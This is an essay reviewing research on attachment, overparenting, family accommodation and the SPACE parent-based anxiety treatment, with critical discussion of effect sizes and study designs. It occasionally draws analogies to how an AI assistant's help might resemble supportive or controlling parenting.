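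Later work by the same group had more mixed results. In *The Origins of 12-Month Attachment*, Beebe and colleagues (2010) coded the faces, gaze, touch and posture of mothers and four-month-olds second by second, then tested the babies' attachment at twelve months. Insecure pairs coordinated more tightly than secure ones in some of these channels and more loosely in others. Later attachment had fewer links to how closely the mother adjusted to her baby than to how closely the baby adjusted to her. These findings give some support to Winnicott's suspicion of the mother who knows too well, but they don't identify a single amount of coordination that a carer could aim for.

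### Mismatch and repair

To find out how often mothers and babies are in step, the American psychologist Edward Tronick and Jeffrey Cohn filmed 54 pairs playing face to face when the babies were three, six or nine months old, and coded what each partner was doing from moment to moment. They counted a pair as matched when both were in the same state, such as playing or looking at a toy. Ordinary, healthy pairs were matched only about 30% of the time or less. They kept slipping out of a match and back into one, often within a few seconds, and Tronick called the return a repair.

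In Tronick's still-face experiment, a mother plays normally with her baby and then makes her face blank and unresponsive for a couple of minutes. Most babies smile, babble or reach out to get her to respond, and when this fails they look away and become upset. Tronick and Andrew Gianino found that babies who had experienced more repairs in ordinary play tried harder to get their mothers to respond. Tronick's explanation is that a baby who often gets out of a mismatch learns that mismatches can be repaired and that it can help repair them.

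Tronick's 70% figure measures how often a mother and baby are in different states, although it is often cited as proof that a parent can be wrong 70% of the time. A mother who stays calm while her baby screams is in a different state from the baby, but she is doing what the baby needs. The percentage also depends on how finely the coders divide states. Still, it shows that near-constant matching is not normal, even between mothers and babies who get on well.

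Repair also bears on the disagreement between Kohut and Bacal over whether people gain from the frustration or from the response to it. Tronick's films cannot settle it, because a lapse and its repair occur together there too. The still-face experiment isolates something like a planned lapse, since the mother withdraws on the researcher's instructions, for no reason the baby can see. Babies find this upsetting and often remain fussy for a while after she comes back. The experiment was meant to show how much babies expect a response, so it tests complete withdrawal rather than the small, graduated kind Winnicott had in mind.

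### Getting it right half the time

Later researchers found a weaker link between sensitivity and attachment than Ainsworth had and, in some summaries, a still weaker one among poor families. Either sensitivity matters less than she thought, or observers have been scoring things that matter little to a baby. Woodhouse and colleagues took the second view in *Secure Base Provision* (2020). They studied 83 low-income mothers and their babies, who were chosen because they were unusually irritable. They saw the pairs in the laboratory at four and a half months, visited them at home for three half-hour sessions between seven and nine months, and measured attachment at twelve months.

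*Susan Woodhouse*, White's account for Lehigh University, describes how observers scored whether a baby's need was met in the end. When the baby cried, they checked whether it ended up fully calm against its mother's chest. It did not matter if she took a while to pick the baby up or told it to stop crying first. When the baby was not crying, they checked whether she let it explore without interrupting and remained quietly available. They also noted anything that frightened the baby.

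Mothers who scored well on this measure were more likely to have secure babies, while ordinary sensitivity did not significantly predict security in this group. According to White, a mother who provides a better secure base raises her baby's chance of security from about 30% to 71%. Those figures look like a binomial effect size display, because a correlation of .41 gives 29.5% and 70.5%. If so, they restate the correlation in a form that makes it look somewhat stronger, and are not the observed percentages of secure babies.

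Woodhouse and colleagues say that their effect is eight times as large as the effect of sensitivity in earlier summaries of low-income families. They appear to be comparing shares of variance. A correlation of .41 accounts for about 17% of variance, and .15, an older estimate for sensitivity in poor families, accounts for about 2%. Nivison and colleagues put the correlation for low-income samples at .20, or 4% of variance, which would make the new effect about four times as large, still a striking result for a sample of 83.

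The best-known claim is that calming a baby in at least half of its crying episodes is enough for it to learn to trust its mother. White quotes the researchers as having expected this because infants are good at picking up statistical patterns. The general idea certainly came before the results. Jude Cassidy, who co-wrote the study, had argued in 2013 that attachment may rest on such inferences about probability, and had pointed to earlier work suggesting that holding a baby until it is calm may matter more than general sensitivity.

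The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had registered a threshold of exactly half before anyone saw the data, but White mentions no such plan. No independent team seems to have replicated the threshold either. Researchers who look for a threshold after seeing the data often find one that appears sharper than it is, so "about half" is best treated as a plausible guess about irritable babies and their crying, not as a fixed number for all human care.

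A threshold at half would also mean that the benefit levels off there. A mother who soothes her baby nine times out of ten would do no harm, but her baby would be no more secure than one soothed half the time. Comparing babies above and below the threshold cannot show whether security stays flat from 50% to 100%, because the two groups would also differ if security rose steadily.

The researchers found that babies tolerated some other failures much less well. Woodhouse says that if a mother did something frightening while her baby was crying, such as yelling hard or suddenly looming towards its face, the baby would be insecure even if it happened only once. This is probably because a mother who frightens her baby during a half-hour visit, with a researcher in the room, is likely to do so at other times too, rather than because one bad moment undoes months of care. Intrusive mothers, such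 as those who would not let the baby go beyond arm's length or kept turning its head to face them, also had insecure babies.

A baby can apparently manage with a mother who is slow, clumsy or absent much of the time, but not with one who frightens it or will not leave it alone. A carer who wants to do less can therefore start by intruding less, which seems to be an improvement. Reducing comfort is harder to justify, because the evidence suggests at most that some lack of comfort does no harm.

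### Good-enough care in the family courts

When parents separate, or when the authorities consider taking a child into care, judges have to decide what care is good enough. They must rule in the best interests of the child, a phrase vague enough that lawyers and expert witnesses use psychology to interpret it. In *Attachment Goes to Court* (2021), a statement by seventy researchers, Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues try to correct how courts use attachment theory.

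The statement sets out three principles: children need familiar carers who do not abuse them, continuity of good-enough care is valuable, and children benefit from a network of attachment relationships. The principle of continuity gives a court a reason to keep a child with someone who already looks after them adequately, even if another home might offer more sensitive care. A court that always chose the best available carer could end up moving children whenever a better one appeared. Here "good enough" means a minimum standard of care, and the principle does not depend on Winnicott's claim that carers should adapt less to children as they grow.

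The researchers think courts should look mainly at how carers behave. They disagree about whether a test of attachment should inform custody decisions at all, and they warn against judging one family by the average of many. The correlation between a carer's sensitivity and a baby's security is only .25, so a judge cannot infer from a baby's behaviour in a strange room how well its mother cares for it.

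### Whether reliable care makes people dependent

In 1972, Silvia Bell and Ainsworth reported that babies in the 26 Baltimore families whose mothers ignored their crying went on to cry more, contrary to the common worry among parents that a baby whose mother always comes will learn to cry for everything. Later attempts to repeat the result contradicted one another, according to PsyPost's *Psychologists clash over the safety and effects of the cry it out*. Ayten Bilgin and Dieter Wolke followed 178 infants in Britain to the age of eighteen months and found no sign that leaving a baby to cry had damaged its attachment, but other psychologists dispute this conclusion. The evidence on crying alone does not clearly favour either side.

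Better evidence about independence comes from several years later. In the 1970s, Alan Sroufe and colleagues in Minnesota began to follow the children of mothers living in poverty, and they later ran a nursery class for about forty of them. The teachers did not know how the children had behaved in the Strange Situation. Children who had been secure as babies depended on their teachers less than the others did. Zero to Three's *The Legacy of the First 3 Years* notes that they were less dependent even than avoidant children, who as babies had not gone to their mothers after a separation and had looked independent for their age. Bowlby had predicted this because he thought children whose need for comfort goes unmet become more dependent later.

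*The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure*, a reanalysis of the Minnesota data, found that security in infancy correlated at .20 with teachers' ratings of social competence, at .34 with academic skills, and hardly at all with teachers' reports of aggression and similar behaviour (−.05). Mothers with more education were also more likely to have secure babies (.21) and children who did well at school (.38), so some of the link with academic skills may come from the mother's schooling. Security is not a fixed trait either, since children's classifications at twelve and eighteen months correlated at only .34.

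The psychologist Brooke Feeney found something similar in adults, which she named the dependency paradox. People whose partners accepted their dependence when they needed support were more self-sufficient. *The Dependency Paradox in Close Relationships* (2007) reports two studies of couples. Feeney measured how readily people accepted their partner's need for support by asking them and by watching the couples together. She also watched how the partners responded to offers of help while working on a task of their own, and followed couples for six months to see who pursued goals independently.

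Feeney and Roxanne Thrush then asked what a secure base consists of in a marriage. For *Relationship Influences on Exploration in Adulthood* (2010), they filmed 167 married couples while one partner explored something new. They identified three kinds of support from the other partner: being available if needed, not interfering, and encouraging the attempt. Each was associated with bolder exploration.

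Sceptics can point out that couples choose each other, and that a confident, capable person is easier to support. Someone who asks for reassurance six times a day may wear out a patient partner, so that dependence causes the lack of acceptance rather than the reverse. Following couples for six months does not remove this problem, and researchers cannot assign people to spouses.

Even taken at face value, these results are about comfort and confidence. Sroufe's teachers did not measure whether children could tie shoelaces that their mothers had always tied, and Feeney's supportive partners did not do the task themselves. In Feeney's terms, a mother who prompts her daughter at every hesitation over long division is interfering, while one who stays in the room and helps when the girl asks is available. An assistant could follow the second mother by answering reliably when the user asks and otherwise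 staying out of her way. But attachment research provides little evidence about whether the user will still be able to write a letter after the assistant has written fifty for her, which is a question about practice.

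## Surveys and long-term studies of overparenting

Attachment researchers mostly watched whether carers came when children needed them. Overparenting researchers study parents who step in when they aren't needed and do things a nearly grown child could do alone, so their work tests the backfire reason more directly. Foster Cline and Jim Fay introduced the idea of the helicopter parent in 1990, but psychologists have only studied it much since about 2011. Most of what they know comes from questionnaires.

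### What the questionnaires ask

In a typical survey of overparenting, a university student fills in one online form about her parents and herself. For *Helicopter parenting is unrelated to student success and well-being*, Howard, Alexander and Dunn (2020) gave first-year students in Canada a five-item scale. The student rates from 1 to 5 how well sentences such as "My parent solves any crisis I might have" describe her mother and her father. Another item is about parents who make important decisions for her, such as where she lives and which classes she takes.

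Other scales use different questions. *The Relationship Between Overparenting and Social Avoidance Among Emerging Adults* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gave 1,161 Chinese college students ten items, including "My father/mother is too controlling of me and my life". *Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being* (Wang, Boele and colleagues, 2025) asked students in Hong Kong how often their mother had tried to solve a problem before they experienced it, and how often she had used social media to follow their day. When children are small, parents answer instead. According to Fatherly's *Science Suggests Parents Are Taking Parenting Too Far*, one such item was "I dress my child even if he/she can do it alone".

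The item about solving a problem in advance describes anticipatory help almost exactly, but the item about being "too controlling" requires the student to judge the parent's behaviour. Suppose two mothers phone their daughters every evening, and one daughter enjoys the calls while the other dreads them. Only the daughter who dreads them will agree that her mother is too controlling, so the scale counts the same behaviour as overparenting in one family and not in the other. Scores on a scale like this are bound to show some link with unhappiness, because they partly measure whether the student minds.

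Zhang and Ji (2023), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, found more than ten published questionnaires in use and warned that sharing a name does not prove they measure the same thing. Howard and colleagues note that some count advice and regular contact as overparenting, though both are normal for parents of students. Still, parents' answers give some information about their behaviour. In *The Parental Overprotection Scale*, by Clarke, Cooper and Creswell (2013), the mothers of 90 children aged seven to twelve filled in a scale and then did mildly stressful tasks with their child. The mothers' scores correlated with how they behaved.

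### How strong the link is

Zhang and Ji combined 52 articles covering 20,357 people, with an average age of about twenty. Overparenting correlated with depression (*r* = .15), anxiety (*r* = .14), and a broader group of internalizing symptoms that included stress, worry and general distress (*r* = .19).

A correlation of .15 is small. In a random pair of students from one of these surveys, the one whose parents score higher for overparenting will also be the more depressed about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overparenting accounts for about 2% of the variance in depression, compared with about 6% for maternal sensitivity and babies' attachment.

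Even .15 may be too high. Zhang and Ji found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results are less likely to be published. For anxiety, however, unpublished work such as student theses showed a stronger link (.19) than journal articles did (.11), the opposite of the usual pattern. Zhang and Ji suspect that lower-quality studies exaggerate the effect.

*Alternation of Love and Hate among Parents and Offspring* (2025), a synthesis of 44 studies with 21,607 people, includes Chinese-language research that Zhang and Ji left out. It reports correlations of .20 for depression and .16 for anxiety. The two syntheses share many studies, so this is only partly an independent check. The preprint needs careful handling because its abstract and results section give different correlations for subjective well-being (.09 and −.01), and because it wrongly describes Zhang and Ji as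 finding the opposite link with anxiety.

*Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) combined 111 effects from 53 studies. Students with helicopter parents reported more internalizing problems and adjusted less well to academic work. They also had weaker self-regulation (control of their own feelings and behaviour) and less self-efficacy (confidence that they could manage what they had to do). Whether the helicopter parent was the mother or the father made no difference.

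These outcomes are more relevant than attachment to whether someone can still write a letter after an assistant has written fifty for her. But self-efficacy is a belief about one's abilities, so measuring it can miss a real loss of skill or suggest one that hasn't happened.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns students. None of the studies that Zhang and Ji combined sampled children under twelve or families with low incomes. The lack of younger children makes it hard to test Winnicott's claim that the right amount of help falls as a child grows. Zhang and Ji found no difference by age, but almost all their participants were between adolescence and the mid-twenties. The 2025 synthesis found a stronger link between overparenting and anxiety among adults (.175) than among adolescents (.113), as Winnicott would have expected.

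### Frustrated needs

Most researchers explain the link with self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, people need three things to do well psychologically: autonomy, the sense that they direct their own actions; competence, the sense that they can do things effectively; and relatedness, the sense of being close to others.

Suppose a nineteen-year-old has fallen behind with an essay, and her father emails her lecturer and gets her an extension. She did not decide to ask for it, she has not found out whether she could have asked for it herself, and she may suspect that her father doesn't trust her to. She may also feel looked after. Zhang and Ji point out that overparenting can support relatedness while it frustrates autonomy, and that a child may give up some independence to keep a controlling parent's approval. According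 to the theory, the child is still worse off, because satisfying one need does not make up for another that is unmet.

*Overparenting and psychological well-being of emerging adult children* (Hong and Cui, 2023) provides some support for this explanation. In both the United States and China, students' needs were less satisfied if their parents overparented them.

Researchers disagree about which need matters most. In *Helicopter parenting and competence frustration*, Dolan (2024) reports that frustrated competence connected helicopter parenting with poorer adjustment to college among first-semester students. Wang and colleagues followed students over an academic year and found that after a fortnight in which a student's mother had hovered more than usual, the student felt less autonomy and less closeness to others, but no less competence. A fortnight may be too short to change a student's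 sense of competence. Still, the link to competence, the part of the theory that matters most for lost skill, did not hold up in this more demanding test.

### Do anxious children draw more help?

A first-year student phones home in tears in October. His mother starts ringing every evening and looks up his timetable so that she can remind him about deadlines. In November he fills in a questionnaire, and his answers show a hovering mother and an anxious son. Cases like his can produce a real correlation between hovering and anxiety in a survey, even though the anxiety came first.

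About 92% of the studies that Zhang and Ji combined surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether the overparenting or the distress came first. In the few that followed people over time, Zhang and Ji found links of similar size whether researchers measured the parenting first or the distress first. They concluded that each probably contributes to the other.

Šutić, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Parenting and adolescent anxiety within families*, tested the order of events more closely. Every two weeks for a year, they asked 256 Dutch adolescents, averaging fourteen years old, and 176 of their parents about anxiety, intrusiveness (whether the parent interfered and needed to know everything) and autonomy support (help that leaves the choice and the effort with the child). When they compared families, they found the usual pattern that adolescents with more intrusive parents were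 more anxious.

The researchers then compared each family with itself over time. Adolescents were more anxious than usual in fortnights when a parent was more intrusive than usual. Two weeks after an adolescent had been more anxious than usual, the parents were more intrusive and less supportive of autonomy. But adolescents were no more anxious two weeks after their parents had been more intrusive than usual. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance and expected effects in both directions.

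Wang and colleagues used nearly the same method with 350 first-year students in Hong Kong, who reported every two weeks on their mothers, their needs and their moods. They found an effect from parent to child. After a mother hovered more than usual, the student's sense of autonomy and closeness fell, and the student then felt fewer good emotions and more bad ones.

Both results can be true. The Dutch adolescents were younger, and the researchers measured anxiety rather than mood. The Hong Kong students were all living at home because of pandemic restrictions, so a hovering mother was harder to avoid. Wang and colleagues also found that the links within a single fortnight differed from the later ones, sometimes in direction, so a survey taken on one day could be misleading. Neither team could rule out events that affect both parent and child, such as approaching exams.

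Long-term studies are mostly consistent with parents affecting children, but they are weaker evidence. In *Overparenting, Parent-Child Conflict and Anxiety among Chinese Adolescents*, Leung (2021) surveyed 1,074 young adolescents in Hong Kong three times and found that conflict with the mother linked her overparenting to the child's later anxiety. *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students*, a 2026 Chinese study, also has three waves and reports that students who began with more helicopter parenting had more depressive symptoms at the end.

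The best evidence on young children comes from a 2012 study that Fatherly describes. Researchers followed 200 children from about kindergarten age, and those with over-involved mothers were more likely to be anxious at nine, even after the researchers adjusted for the children's initial anxiety. This makes it less likely that early anxiety explains the whole result. But an early measure of anxiety misses some of a child's temperament, and a mother may notice her child's timidity before it shows up on a questionnaire.

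### Who is answering

In the studies that Zhang and Ji combined, overparenting correlated with depression at .18 and with anxiety at .16 when students described their parents. When parents described themselves, both correlations were .01. Similarly, *Autonomy and overparenting*, a study of 256 pairs of parents and grown children, found no link between how much parents said they overparented and how much autonomy their children said they had.

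One explanation for the link between overparenting and depression in surveys is that low mood affects how students see their parents. A depressed student may remember a reminder about laundry as nagging, while her cheerful flatmate forgets a similar one. In that case the surveys would show a link even if overparenting did no harm. Vigdal and Brønnick (2022), in *A Systematic Review of "Helicopter Parenting"*, found that most studies report a link with anxiety or depression, but they thought the problems with self-report were too serious for firm conclusions about cause.

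Another explanation is that parents judge themselves poorly. Few would tell a researcher that they control their child's life, and those who do control it usually think they are helping. Zhang and Ji lean towards the explanation that parents and children see things differently. They compared studies in which one person answered both sets of questions with studies in which different people did, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring, although only a minority of the studies used parents' answers.

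A defender of self-determination theory could also say that the child's view is the right one to use, because help does harm only when the child experiences it as control. This is a fair point, but it would mean that nobody can tell from a parent's behaviour alone whether she is doing too much.

### Shared genes

Anxious parents tend to have anxious children, partly for genetic reasons. If anxious parents also hover, the hovering will correlate with the child's anxiety even if it has no effect. Yaffe (2024), in *Parental Overprotection and Locus of Control*, surveyed 316 parents and found a strong direct link between a parent's anxiety and the child's. Mothers' overprotection accounted for only part of that link. The parents reported on both themselves and the child.

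Twins help researchers separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If mothers treat identical twins more similarly than fraternal twins, the children's genes must be influencing how their mothers treat them.

The British psychologist Thalia Eley and colleagues used this method in *Does Childhood Anxiety Evoke Maternal Control?* (2010). Observers rated how controlling mothers were during a task with their eight-year-old twins, so the ratings did not rely on the child's or the parent's opinion. The children's genes accounted for about 63% of the differences in how controlling the mothers were, and these genes overlapped considerably with those that influenced the children's anxiety. The researchers concluded that anxious children probably prompt their mothers to be more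 controlling, which fits the findings from the Dutch families. But one session at age eight cannot show the effects of years of control.

Eley and another team later studied Swedish twins who had become parents. An adolescent whose mother is an identical twin shares as many genes with that aunt as with her mother. If genes alone passed on anxiety, her anxiety should resemble her aunt's as much as her mother's. But Eley's team found that adolescents' anxiety was linked to their own parents' anxiety in a way that shared genes could not explain. So parents probably pass on some anxiety through how they live with their children. Overparenting may be one way, but a child can also learn to worry by watching a parent who worries.

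Comparing the same family across fortnights also rules out genes as an explanation, because they don't change. The Hong Kong result is therefore some of the better evidence that hovering lowers young people's mood, at least briefly.

### Amount of help or control

Karen Fingerman and colleagues reported in *Helicopter Parents and Landing Pad Kids* (2012) that grown children whose parents gave them intense support were better adjusted and more satisfied with their lives than those who got less. They defined intense support as several kinds of help, such as advice, money or emotional support, several times a week. Both generations tended to think this was more than parents should give.

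This finding conflicts with the surveys only if all help is the same. Fingerman's team measured how much help parents gave, while scales with items such as "too controlling" measure whether the parents took over. For example, a student's mother might drive her to six flat viewings that the student chose and lend her the deposit, which is a lot of help with almost no control. Or the mother might pick the flat herself and send her daughter the address, which could take less time but leaves the daughter with no say.

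Howard and colleagues surveyed 460 Canadian first-year students in September and again in December about helicopter parenting and about how warm, involved and supportive of autonomy their parents were. They sorted the students into three groups based on their parents' behavior and their own reasons for being at university. The groups differed mainly in parental warmth, involvement and support for autonomy. Students in the group lowest on these were more depressed and adjusted less well to university, but they had already been more depressed than the others in September. Helicopter parenting was low on average, about the same in all three groups, and not meaningfully related to how the students were doing in December. Students who reported more helicopter parenting also reported slightly more ordinary involvement and no less warmth.

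Their exploratory analyses found three exceptions, all of which depended on how interested students were in studying for its own sake. Among students with average or lower interest, helicopter parenting was associated with more depressive symptoms and poorer adjustment to academic work. Among the few who were extremely interested, it was associated with better social adjustment. Howard and colleagues warn that these effects are small and may not appear in a new sample.

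In *Parenting Styles in Emerging Adulthood*, published in the journal *Youth*, Jensen, Navarro and colleagues (2024) also looked for types of parent. They surveyed 680 American college students and expected to find a group of parents who overparented, but found none. The four groups they found were two that were authoritarian, one that may have been indulgent, and one that was average in everything. This suggests that overparenting is a matter of degree rather than a distinct type of parenting, and that old-fashioned control may account for much of what surveys of overparenting measure.

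Some researchers make this distinction by definition. *Perceived Helicopter Parenting and Learning Burnout in Chinese Adolescents* (2026) defines helicopter parenting as involvement that young people experience as excessive for their age and as limiting their autonomy, and distinguishes it from high involvement. The definition is clear, but it has the same problem as Ainsworth's definition of sensitivity. If overparenting means excessive help, it cannot be the right amount of help, and the research can only show how harmful it is.

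Šutić and colleagues point out that low autonomy support also differs from control. A father who never asks what his son wants to study is not supporting his son's autonomy, but he is not choosing the course for him.

Overall, the surveys give more reason to worry about control than about the amount of help. An assistant that answers forty requests a day from one user is more like the parents in Fingerman's study than the parents who choose their child's flat. It would be more like these controlling parents if it rearranged the user's calendar or replied to her landlord without being asked. But students who get a lot of help still have to attend lectures and sit exams, so we can learn little from these studies about people who hand over a whole task.

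### What intensive parenting gains

Intensive parenting means devoting a lot of time, money and supervision to children, whether or not the parents are controlling. It burdens parents, and those who do it must think it benefits their children. The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti argue in *Love, Money, and Parenting* (2019) that these parents are often right.

In their account, parents care about how their children will fare as adults and choose a style of parenting that suits the economy. When incomes are fairly equal, a child who spends her afternoons climbing trees gives up little, so parents can be relaxed. They push harder when a good degree makes a large difference to pay, because those afternoons could have gone to schoolwork. This would explain why American parents have become more intensive since the 1970s, as inequality has grown, and why Scandinavian parents put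 more weight on imagination and independence.

Doepke and Zilibotti also distinguish authoritarian parents, who restrict what a child can do, from authoritative parents, who try to shape what she wants by explaining and encouraging, and then leave more of the choice to her. Permissive parents do little of either. Using international school tests, the two economists show that children whose parents often talk with them, including about school, score higher, even among parents with similar education. In American data that follow young people into adulthood, children of authoritative parents go furthest in education. These results fit the distinction between amount and control, since the children who did best had parents who were heavily involved without being authoritarian.

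These are still correlations, and parents talk more about school with children who like it. Studies of how much time parents spend with their children are less encouraging. Milkie and colleagues, in *Does the Amount of Time Mothers Spend With Children or Adolescents Matter?* (2015), used American time diaries and found that the hours a mother spent with children aged three to eleven had no clear relation to their behaviour, emotions or school results. Among adolescents, more time doing things with their mothers was associated with less delinquency.

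*Are Children Spending Too Much Time on Enrichment Activities?* (Caetano, Caetano and Nielsen, 2024) examines homework, reading and lessons outside school. The economists tried to remove the effect of family background, and concluded that an additional hour of enrichment does nothing for the average child's academic skills and harms other skills, such as getting on with people. They think the extra hour displaces sleep, play and time with friends. This is evidence that the benefits of help peak, but the harm here comes from what the help crowds out rather than from a parent taking over.

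Intensive parenting can also benefit one family without benefiting families overall. If a tutor gets one girl into a university with a fixed number of places, another child stays out. The parents Doepke and Zilibotti describe are behaving sensibly given what other parents do, but all of them might be happier if they could agree to do less. A job applicant whose rivals all use an AI assistant is in much the same position.

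### Whether the findings hold across cultures

About two thirds of the studies that Zhang and Ji combined come from the United States, but those from elsewhere gave similar results. The link between overparenting and depression or anxiety was about as strong in individualist countries as in collectivist ones, where people put more weight on the family and the group. However, the link was stronger in samples with more students from ethnic minorities. Zhang and Ji suggest that these students may already face more stress, or that their families may find it harder to turn to mental health services and so step in themselves.

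The link between overparenting and life satisfaction varies more by culture. In the 2025 synthesis, overparenting was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction in non-Western samples (*r* = .15) but not in Western ones. Hong and Cui also found that the link between overparenting and unmet needs differed in strength between the United States and China.

*Perceived Helicopter Parenting and Korean Emerging Adults' Psychological Adjustment* (Lee and Kang, 2018) suggests how hovering could go with both higher life satisfaction and more anxiety. The study looked at whether hovering might affect young Koreans through affection between parent and child and through pressure to have the career the parents want. A young man whose mother calls his department to ask about his internship may take it as love and still dread her next question about it, so he could report being both more satisfied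 and more anxious.

Outside English-speaking countries, researchers have mostly used translations of Western questionnaires. Zhang and Ji warn that these may miss differences in what overparenting means across cultures, so the correlations may be similar partly because everyone answered the same Western questions.

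## Experiments and trials in which parents held back help

The researchers who followed the Dutch and Hong Kong families did not intervene, so they could only look at which change came first. Other researchers have told adults how to behave, or trained them, and then compared the children. Laboratory experiments take about an hour and show the effect of a single episode of too much help. Treatment trials last for weeks and sometimes follow families for years, but they mostly enrol children who already have a problem.

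### When an adult finishes the puzzle

In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (Leonard and colleagues, 2021), four- and five-year-olds worked on a hard puzzle beside an adult researcher. With some children, the adult soon remarked that the puzzle was hard and finished it. With others, the adult asked questions and gave hints while the child did the work. Each child then tried to open a wooden box that the researchers had secretly glued shut. Children whose puzzle the adult had finished gave up on the box sooner than those who had received hints.

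Both groups got help, so the result supports the surveys' distinction between controlling a child and how much help she gets. A child whose puzzle an adult finishes may conclude that she is bad at puzzles, or may learn that somebody will do it for her if she waits. Giving up early on a box that cannot open does no harm in itself, and the researchers measured persistence only minutes after the puzzle, with an adult the child hardly knew. The effect may be larger when a parent takes over every day, or the child may get used to it.

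An older experiment measured skill rather than persistence. Wood, Wood and Middleton (1978), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*, had a tutor teach three- and four-year-olds to build a pyramid from interlocking blocks. Some children mainly watched demonstrations, some got only spoken instructions, and with some the tutor switched between the two. With the rest, the tutor gave more specific help after a mistake and less after a success. These children could do the most by themselves afterwards. This rule is close to Winnicott's graduated failure of adaptation, except that the tutor also increased help again whenever the child got stuck. The experiment was small and tested the children straight after the lesson.

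### Mothers told to take charge

In two other experiments, psychologists asked mothers to be controlling. In a pilot study, *Do Controlling Maternal Behaviours Increase State Anxiety in Children's Responses to a Social Threat?*, De Wilde and Rapee (2008) had 26 children aged seven to thirteen prepare a short speech with their mothers. They randomly assigned some mothers to take over the preparation and others to interfere as little as possible. The children then prepared a second speech alone, and those whose mothers had taken over earlier were more anxious while giving it.

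Thirlwall and Creswell (2010), in *The Impact of Maternal Control on Children's Anxious Cognitions, Behaviours and Affect*, trained 24 mothers of four- and five-year-olds to act in both controlling and non-controlling ways, then compared how each child responded to the two. When their mothers were controlling, the children expected to do worse at their speech and felt less happy about it. Children who were already prone to anxiety also looked more anxious. Timid children may therefore attract more control, as the twin studies suggest, and also suffer more from it.

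Parents can affect a child's confidence without helping with the task. *Intergenerational Transmission of Anxious Information Processing Biases*, a review, describes an experiment by Burstein and Ginsburg in which parents learned to act either anxious or calm before their children, aged eight to twelve, took a spelling test. Each child took one test after each kind of behaviour. Children thought more negatively about the test when a parent had seemed anxious, and the effect appeared stronger with fathers. Holding back help may therefore do a child little good if the parent, especially a father, looks worried.

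In these experiments, unlike in the surveys, the researchers decided when a child met a controlling or anxious parent. But the effects they found lasted minutes. A normally relaxed mother who suddenly starts dictating her son's speech may also unsettle him because she is acting out of character, whereas a mother who always does it would not be.

### Family accommodation

Family accommodation means relatives changing their behaviour to spare an anxious person distress. According to *Family Accommodation and Separation Anxiety*, an estimated 95–100% of parents of children with anxiety disorders do this to some degree. Some let the child sleep in their bed or stay for the whole of a birthday party, while others speak for a shy child or stop inviting guests.

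*Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* uses negative reinforcement to explain why accommodating a child's fear backfires. In negative reinforcement, people repeat whatever makes something unpleasant stop. For example, a boy who is afraid of dogs asks to cross the road, his father crosses with him, and the fear drops at once. The boy learns that crossing relieves his fear, but not that the dog would have walked past. His father also learns to cross, because it stopped the boy's crying.

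The girl with the long division lacked practice at a skill, but this boy may already be able to walk past a dog. He keeps missing the chance to find out that he can bear it. A chatbot that patiently answers the same worried question thirty times a night could keep an anxious adult from learning that they can bear the worry, as the father does with his son.

### How parents withdraw one accommodation

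Eli Lebowitz, a psychologist at the Yale Child Study Center, developed a treatment called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), in which the therapist works only with the parents. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a plan for a study using the Dutch translation, describes the usual course as twelve weekly one-hour sessions. The treatment might be used, for example, with the parents of a ten-year-old girl who worries that something will happen to her mother and texts her from school a dozen times a day, and whose mother always replies immediately.

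1. The therapist and the parents discuss the girl's anxiety and why reducing accommodation may help.
2. The parents practise supportive responses, which accept that the fear is real and also express confidence that the child can cope with it. "You'll be fine" leaves out the acceptance, and "You poor thing, I'll come and get you" leaves out the confidence.
3. They go through everything the family does because of the girl's anxiety. Besides the texts, her father may have stopped working late, and nobody may mention illness at dinner.
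4. They choose one of these to change, in this case the texts.
5. They make a detailed plan. From Monday her mother will answer one text a day, at lunchtime, and they decide what she will do if the girl gets the school office to ring her.
6. They tell the girl in a letter. It says that they know how bad the worry feels and are sure she can handle it, and it explains exactly what her mother will do differently.
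7. They keep to the plan, even if the girl is furious for a week. The programme has extra modules on how to deal with a child's reactions.
8. Once the change has settled, they choose another accommodation.

Every item in the plan is something the parents do. The girl can go on texting, and nobody has to force her to be brave or punish her for being frightened. The plan is easier to carry out because it does not depend on her cooperation, but this also means that she has no say in it, although her parents tell her about it in advance. They are reducing a kind of help against her wishes and for her own good, which is paternalism in the sense given earlier, though few people would object to it with a ten-year-old.

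### The SPACE trial

Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, compared SPACE with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the best-established talking treatment, in which the child learns about anxiety and practises coping with it. They randomly assigned 124 children aged seven to fourteen with anxiety disorders, 64 to SPACE and 60 to CBT. Both treatments took twelve sessions. Parents in the CBT group received only information about their child's therapy (Hicklin, *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*).

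This noninferiority trial tested whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand. It was not, whether evaluators, parents or children rated the anxiety. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that about 60% of the children in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder after treatment, as judged by evaluators who did not know which treatment each child had received. In the SPACE group, 87.5% of the children had improved significantly, compared with 75.5% in the CBT group. These figures are from the end of treatment, so they don't show how long the gains lasted.

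The result is impressive for a treatment in which the anxious child never sees a therapist. Still, with about sixty children in each group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of fifteen percentage points. Only 97 of the 124 children completed all the sessions and assessments. The trial also had no untreated group, so it cannot show directly that SPACE works better than waiting without treatment, although CBT has done so in other trials. *Tele-SPACE*, a study of 50 mothers who took the course in groups by video, found that their children's anxiety fell, but it had no comparison group.

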